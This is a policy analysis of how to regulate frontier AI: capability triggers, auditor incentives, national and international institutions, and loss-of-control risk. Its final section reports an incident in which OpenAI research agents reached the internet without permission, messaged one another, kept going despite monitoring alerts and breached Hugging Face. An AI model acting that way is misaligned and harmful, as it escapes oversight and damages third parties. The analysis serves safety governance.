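An auditor who finds that a model can help someone grow a virus needs a standard for how much help is too much. Such a standard requires a quantity that everyone defines the same way, a test that gives similar results when repeated, a threshold tied to harm, and a way to revise it.

Speed limits have all four parts. Police measure speed in kilometres per hour with a radar gun, crash records link higher speeds to more deaths, and a council can change the limit.

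Lawmakers and companies have proposed four main triggers for extra duties on AI developers, but none works as well as a speed limit.

| Trigger | Defined quantity | Repeatable test | Threshold tied to harm | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, given the developer's records | Loosely, and less so each year | Easy, but needed often |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | No | Easy |
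| Measured dangerous ability | Only for specific tasks | Partly | The closest of the four | Slow, because good tests take months |
| General ability | Several competing measures | Yes, on shared texts or tasks | Not yet shown | Easy |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate compute before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations (FLOP), which is just over the EU's threshold.

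The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP both date from 2023. European negotiators chose the lower figure, which covered only the few most capable models of the time. The leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order that October used 10²⁶, which was more than any known model had used and would cover the next generation. California later adopted the same number. Both figures were guesses about where the frontier was or soon would be, and nobody had evidence that serious harm begins at either.

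Such a guess goes out of date because better software lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The 2026 figure is below even the European threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a 4 December statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law does not require developers to publish a transparency report for a model below that threshold, even if it is the best on the market. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵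 for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

The disclosure is also bad news for international agreements that rely on counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to matter. A hidden site too small for satellites to find reliably could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under a year. A reply points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

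Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, would help for about two years if the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year. It would also cover more harmless models, which is tolerable if the only duty is to notify a regulator or run a test, but much less so if the duty is to stop.

### Company revenue

Accountants already measure revenue, and companies have strong legal reasons not to misstate it. A revenue test also spares small firms from paperwork they cannot afford. But it measures a company's ability to pay for safety work, not the danger of its models. The test could cover a firm that earns billions from advertising and trains nothing dangerous. It could also miss dangerous models at a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, as in King's example.

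Timing widens the gap because California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that grew from $100 million in 2025 to $5 billion in 2026 would escape the duties of a large developer until January 2027, and could release several generations of models in that time. Revenue works reasonably well for deciding who should pay for an expensive audit, provided that another measure is used to identify dangerous models.

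### If-then thresholds for dangerous abilities

In their safety frameworks, companies try to measure danger directly, through if-then commitments. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company commits to applying specified safeguards before using or releasing it. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

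For biology, the frameworks commonly use two levels. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the lower level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the higher level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic likewise distinguishes non-novel from novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower level. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

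These thresholds address the right concern, because people fear that a model will help someone make a weapon. But words such as "meaningful" are ambiguous. A novice with a model might answer more exam questions, finish an experiment sooner, or complete a procedure they would otherwise have failed. Only the last is close to the harm, and it is by far the most expensive to test.

AI helps novices a great deal on written and computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to or above the level of human experts. On one coding task involving DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it.

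### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

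Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose which materials to request from a list that included useless ones. Three of their five tasks modelled the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use routinely.

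Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The gap in AI's favor was largest for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They had trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

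This is good evidence that written tests exaggerated how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in practice, but weaker evidence that the help was negligible, because so few people finished. Even if AI had doubled the number of finishers from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5, which was released more than a year after the trial began.

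A regulator could turn the trial into a standard by setting a threshold, which might be 2, for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of a 6.6% success rate. By the time they had recruited and trained 640 novices and watched them for eight weeks, the developer would probably have released another model. A trial of easier tasks, which more people complete, would need fewer participants, but the tasks would resemble weapon-making less.

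### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

A developer can test only for the dangers it has thought of. A measure of general ability might give warning of the others, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed one that every large developer already calculates. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of n tokens, it is

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems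 and act as an assistant.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of about 2. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That milestone might be a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable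 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which is an important advantage in a trigger. If a better method produces a better predictor from the same number of operations, perplexity falls but the FLOP count does not change. A perplexity trigger would therefore register much of the progress that Anthropic says compute thresholds miss.

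Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, so they predict it equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Scoring every model on the same unpublished text, per character instead of per token, would largely solve this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare such a dataset.

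Lower perplexity does not guarantee better answers. Suppose two models each answer two questions with two options. One assigns the right option a probability of 51% both times, so it picks correctly twice and has a perplexity of 1.96. The other assigns the right options 99% and 45%, so it gets one wrong, yet its perplexity is 1.50. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity will not always select the more accurate model. Perplexity and accuracy usually improve together over large bodies of text, but small differences in perplexity are weak evidence that one model is more accurate.

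### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and sets out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

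| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores on OpenAI's graph barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

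Ivanov's analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, suggests how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, at constant perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore have cut the pace by about half at most. The effect could be smaller in practice, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their effort elsewhere. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

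Kaplan also fears that developers would put that effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports this view and says Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make loss of control more likely by pushing developers towards reinforcement learning.

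The remaining drawback is that a company could worsen its score on purpose with almost no loss of capability. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual change to the training data was research or evasion. Larsen and colleagues also worry about improvements that companies discover but are not allowed to use, which could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended or a company broke it.

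They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend. Kaplan's remark that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability, but not an upper one, suggests that the standard is best used to require extra tests for models with very low loss, without exempting models with high loss.

Kaplan would add three measures: the model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Even METR's eleven-week inquiry at Anthropic left a wide range of plausible answers to a closely related question. General-ability scores depend on tests that become less useful as models improve. According to Understanding AI, the best models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025. Companies then stopped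 reporting MMLU scores because errors in the questions make scores much above 93% impossible without cheating.

### How fast standards bodies work

Even a good measure needs someone who can keep it up to date. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures meant to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. These standards are for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. For frontier models, the EU relies on the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months.

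American guidance is voluntary and has also moved slowly. CAISI's predecessor published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance tells developers how to plan for misuse and measure it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

AI models can go from failing a test to mastering it faster than a committee can draft a standard based on it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one. If a committee had begun work in March on a rule for models scoring 50% or more, a model would have crossed that threshold within eight months. More broadly, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities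 progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024.

Standards bodies are well placed to solve the problem of the 30-point gap between the two setups. They could specify which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets, how much it may spend on each and who chooses the prompts. These rules would stay useful longer than any one test. The tests and thresholds need a faster process, such as a technical body that replaces them every few months under a law that specifies only the harm to prevent. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this process, in which licensed verifiers would propose their own methods. The drawback of frequent revision is that a developer starting a long training run in January cannot know which test its model will face in June.

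### A measure that predicts harm

Even with a better process, regulators would still have to choose thresholds by judgement, because nobody has shown that a particular score on any of these measures predicts harm outside the laboratory. Pachocki writes of the abilities expected near the proposed limit, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

Researchers could find out by recording models' scores before release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. In biology, they could repeat the novice trial with four or five successive models whose written test scores differ widely. If laboratory success rose steadily with the written score, regulators could rely on the cheaper written test and repeat the laboratory trial occasionally. If laboratory success hardly changed, or jumped at a point that the written scores did not predict, regulators would know not to use the written score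 as a threshold.

In biology, laboratory trials with harmless viruses are as close as anyone can responsibly get to the real harm. Cybersecurity allows a more direct check because attacks are common enough to count. Before each release, evaluators could publish a model's hacking score and a forecast of how many break-ins would involve it over the next six months, then compare the forecast with reports from companies, insurers and police. They would have to allow for how many people used the model, which safeguards it had and how quickly defenders repaired their software. If the forecasts were accurate over several releases, regulators could set a threshold at the score where expected damage becomes unacceptable.

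## Who should set the rules and enforce them?

Somebody has to set a limit on expected damage and be able to stop a developer whose model exceeds it. That could be the developer's own board, a government-licensed private verifier, a national AI institute, a regulator or an international body.

| Institution | Independence | Expertise | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Low, since directors answer for the company's success | High, with full access to staff and records | Can stop any project, but only in its own company | Days |
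| Licensed private verifier | Depends on who chooses and pays it | High, since it can pay market salaries | Can inspect and report, but not give orders | Weeks to months |
| National AI institute | High towards companies, less so towards its own government | High if it has the money to hire | Usually none | Weeks |
| Regulator | Fairly high, though open to lobbying and political pressure | Often limited by public-sector pay | Fines, orders and recalls | Days for an emergency order, years for a contested fine |
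| International body | Depends on its member states | Would have to borrow from national institutes | Whatever a treaty grants | Years to set up |

A board can stop a training run on the day it hears of a problem, and the White House accord relies on this power by placing a committee of independent directors above the other controls. But a board's legal power has little effect if the people who must carry out its decisions refuse. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but directors who halted a profitable model for safety reasons could face the same pressure.

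A regulator can act without the staff's goodwill. The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, and the US government has shown that existing powers can work quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US export-control decision. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that all users lost access and that Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. A law with published standards and hearings would work more slowly, but it would give companies some way to correct an official's mistake.

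### When the audited company pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license verifiers, but each of the largest developers would hire its own. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay $20 million a year. If a damning report drives one of them away, the verifier loses a fifth of its income. A lenient report costs it nothing unless somebody discovers the mistake. Judging whether safeguards are adequate involves many close calls, so the verifier can favor the company without lying by giving it the benefit of the doubt.

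The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for four changes:

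- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The flat fee was 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

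Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The gap was wider for particulates. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, while standard audits cited only 7%. The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not from choosing more honest firms.

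Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the drop in emissions at 28%. However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's finding that safeguards are inadequate would not by itself be a violation, so honest verifiers might change less than the bill's supporters hope.

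### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Gujarat's old audit system already had the kind of safeguards people propose for AI. The state certified its auditors, re-examined them every two years, barred them from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. This suggests that licensing AI verifiers will not protect the public if companies still choose and pay them.

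Central payment would be easy to copy, since developers could pay a levy that a public body uses to hire the verifiers. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the trial, and any certified team could take the readings. But only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise, so a lottery might send experts on deception to judge the risk of biological weapons. An official could match verifiers to tasks by skill, but could then show favouritism.

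The small number of firms worsens the conflict of interest in one way and eases it in another. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so losing one meant losing about 7% of its work, compared with 20% for the verifier with five clients. But a developer with only three licensed verifiers to choose from will soon run out of alternatives if it dismisses each one that criticises it.

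Repeated readings would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to reproduce for frontier AI. The engineers in Gujarat sampled the same chimney with the same equipment and compared the two numbers, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A public body could instead repeat specific tests, or plant faults and pay verifiers according to how many they found. Auditors in Gujarat reported markedly more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, although that comparison was not randomised.

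Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat still adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Paying AI verifiers centrally would also give them a reason to please the officials who hire them. The recent history of America's national AI institute shows that this is a practical concern.

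### The American and British institutes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It grew out of a 2023 executive order, and no statute establishes it. It tests models with companies' permission and cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay its release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, to evaluate models before and after release.

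Two proposals from June 2026 would establish CAISI in law. One is a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), and the other is a shorter bill that the House science committee approved unanimously. The draft would mainly have CAISI run evaluations and write guidelines and voluntary standards, so CAISI would become permanent but gain little power over developers.

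The dispute over its budget is partly a dispute over what it is for.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Total for fiscal 2026, including part of a government technology loan | About $15 million |
| House committee bill, for each year from 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version | $26 million |
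| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| America First Policy Institute's recommendation | $50–100 million |
| IFP's recommendation, with 184 staff | At least $84 million |
| Obernolte's amendment to the committee bill | $100 million |

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration's figure comes from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), which lists helping American AI dominate foreign competitors among the reasons for the increase, along with testing for cyber and biological threats. The estimate that includes the loan comes from IFP.

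IFP's full plan would cost about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 33 people. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so IFP's plan would bring CAISI roughly level with it. The British institute has relied on agreements with developers, which shows that a national body can build expertise without legal powers.

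CAISI's independence has suffered more visibly than its budget. Its first choice of director in 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had become involved in the centre's work and that centre officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

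IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, and considers its autonomy more important than its size. Access to the White House becomes a problem when the officials who receive the test results also decide which results others may see. The British institute publishes unwelcome findings, such as its December warning about monitoring. Unless CAISI does the same, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable verdict on a model comes from CAISI's testers or from the White House.

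### Should federal law override state law?

CAISI's position remains uncertain, and the strongest American duties on frontier developers come from state laws. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that federal rules would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules.

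Trahan's office argued that the federal government can apply standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers better than the states can. This argument has some merit. When a company must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another, the difference does not improve safety. Also, only federal agencies have classified intelligence on foreign attacks and weapons.

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn minimum federal standards into a maximum. States could not fill gaps left by Congress, even if a new danger appeared during the three years of pre-emption. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

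Carson's objection is stronger as long as federal capacity stays small. Replacing three state laws with one federal law makes sense if a well-staffed federal body enforces it, but CAISI's appropriation was at most $10 million. Pre-emption could wait until the federal body is ready to take over from the states, for example once it has licensed its first verifiers and completed a full round of assessments.

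Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, and its term was nearly over, so the dispute will probably carry over to the next Congress. California is planning stricter rules, which would make a single national standard matter more to the companies that want one.

### What the atomic agency can and cannot do

Neither a state nor the federal government can inspect a data centre in another country without that country's consent. People who want an international body often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries that accept its full safeguards must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, weigh and sample the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the country's records. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can declare a breach and report it to the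 UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone or force its way into a building. It found North Korea in breach in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites that inspectors visited. The discovery of that programme in 1991 led to a new protocol that gives inspectors wider rights of access, but only in countries that accept it.

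The comparison between AI and nuclear material works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from a few very specialised plants. It works badly for the models trained on those chips. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can measure, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The IAEA has also for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, while an AI agency would have to revise its equivalent figure continually as training methods improve.

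An AI agency might also have to detect violations faster than the IAEA, which aims to detect a diversion of nearly weapon-ready material within about a month. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so monthly inspections might discover the run only when the model was complete. The agency would therefore need meters that report continuously.

The political bargain was different too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept full inspections. Other countries gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, because most frontier models are there.

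### The September statement

All members of the United Nations met for the first time to discuss AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). After the summer's break-ins, a smaller group went further with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September, and the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day.

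The statement's signatories want companies to submit to compulsory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would be weaker than the IAEA-like body that Dafoe described in 2018, because the statement does not mention sanctions.

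Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories of the frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). An institution without the United States and China could still share tests and expertise, but it would have no authority over most frontier developers.

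Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and the developers also promise to keep a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They agreed only to explore whether a joint body for handling incidents would help. The declaration creates no authority and sets no deadlines or penalties, so its main practical value could be the shared test results.

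### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. According to the Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke describes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI under human control.

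The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, under which humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements that followed the talks. Nobody can check compliance with a promise whose wording is unknown. For example, a system that selects targets and gives an officer five seconds to object might count as human involvement to one side but not to the other.

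The two governments have put a narrower commitment in writing before. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024. IFP wants the governments to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures for frontier AI. American and Chinese researchers are already working on such measures together. The incident channel may be easier to start with, since each government has its own reasons to want a warning if the other loses control of a system.

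### Testing one arrangement against another

Much of the argument about institutions rests on analogies, but some of the choices could be tested by experiment. Suppose a regulator requires six developers to be assessed twice a year in each of five areas of risk, for a total of 60 assessments a year. The developer would choose and pay the verifier for a randomly selected half of them, and the regulator would do so for the other half. A public team would then repeat part of every assessment without warning.

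If verifiers passed faulty safeguards as often as Gujarat's auditors passed illegal emissions, there would be about 17 false passes in two years among the 60 assessments that companies paid for, and about four among the other 60. Such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a smaller effect would take longer to detect. The regulator would also have to stop developers from retaliating, because verifiers would know that being strict in an assigned assessment might lose them the chance of being hired for the next one.

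National institutes such as CAISI and private verifiers could separately examine the same unreleased model, with the same access and the same planted faults. If CAISI found as many faults as a private firm at a similar cost, there would be less reason to give the work to companies with a conflict of interest. If it found far fewer, Congress would know how much the low budget was limiting CAISI's testing.

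Comparing legal powers requires evidence from real incidents. For every serious incident, the authorities could record when each of them learned of it, when it acted and when the developer fixed the problem. If developers repaired faults within days of private advice from CAISI but took months to respond to formal orders from the AI Office, the argument for voluntary cooperation would be strong. If repairs came only after an order or a lawsuit, the argument for binding powers would be stronger. The comparison would have to account for the fact that regulators probably get the harder cases.

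The United States and China could test their incident channel with a drill. Officials on one side would receive a file on a fictional escaped model and decide what to tell the other side. Both sides would record how long usable information took to reach the people who could shut down the affected computers. Several drills with different incidents would show whether the delay was hours or weeks, and whether secrecy, translation or political approval had caused it.

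## Would these measures lower the risk of losing control of AI?

A drill can show how quickly two governments would respond to an escaped AI system, but not whether a law would have prevented the escape. Researchers usually answer such questions by comparing the number of accidents before and after a rule takes effect. They can't make that comparison here because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by getting out of control.

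Waiting for more data would not show whether these measures work. Suppose the yearly risk of such a catastrophe is 1% and a measure lowers it to 0.95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 600,000 years of observation with the measure and as many without it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because four years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 53%.

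Researchers can still judge a measure indirectly. They can trace the steps that would lead to the harm, identify which ones the measure blocks, and check their answer against smaller incidents in which some of those steps occurred. They can then compare the measure's cost with its benefit over a range of plausible risks.

### The steps to a catastrophe

For a loss of control to end in catastrophe, roughly four things have to happen:

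1. Training gives a model a tendency to act against its developer's wishes.
2. The model gets past the barriers meant to contain it.
3. Nobody notices and stops it in time.
4. It does severe damage before anyone regains control.

Suppose the first step has a 50% chance of happening, and the others have chances of 40%, 50% and 20% once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. Halving any one of these numbers halves the total if the others stay the same, but they may not. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may cheat less often but hide it better. The first number would then fall and the third would rise.

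### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face went through the first three steps and did limited damage at the fourth. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never meant to release.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw AI agents (copies of a model that each work on a task) reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking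 tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again.

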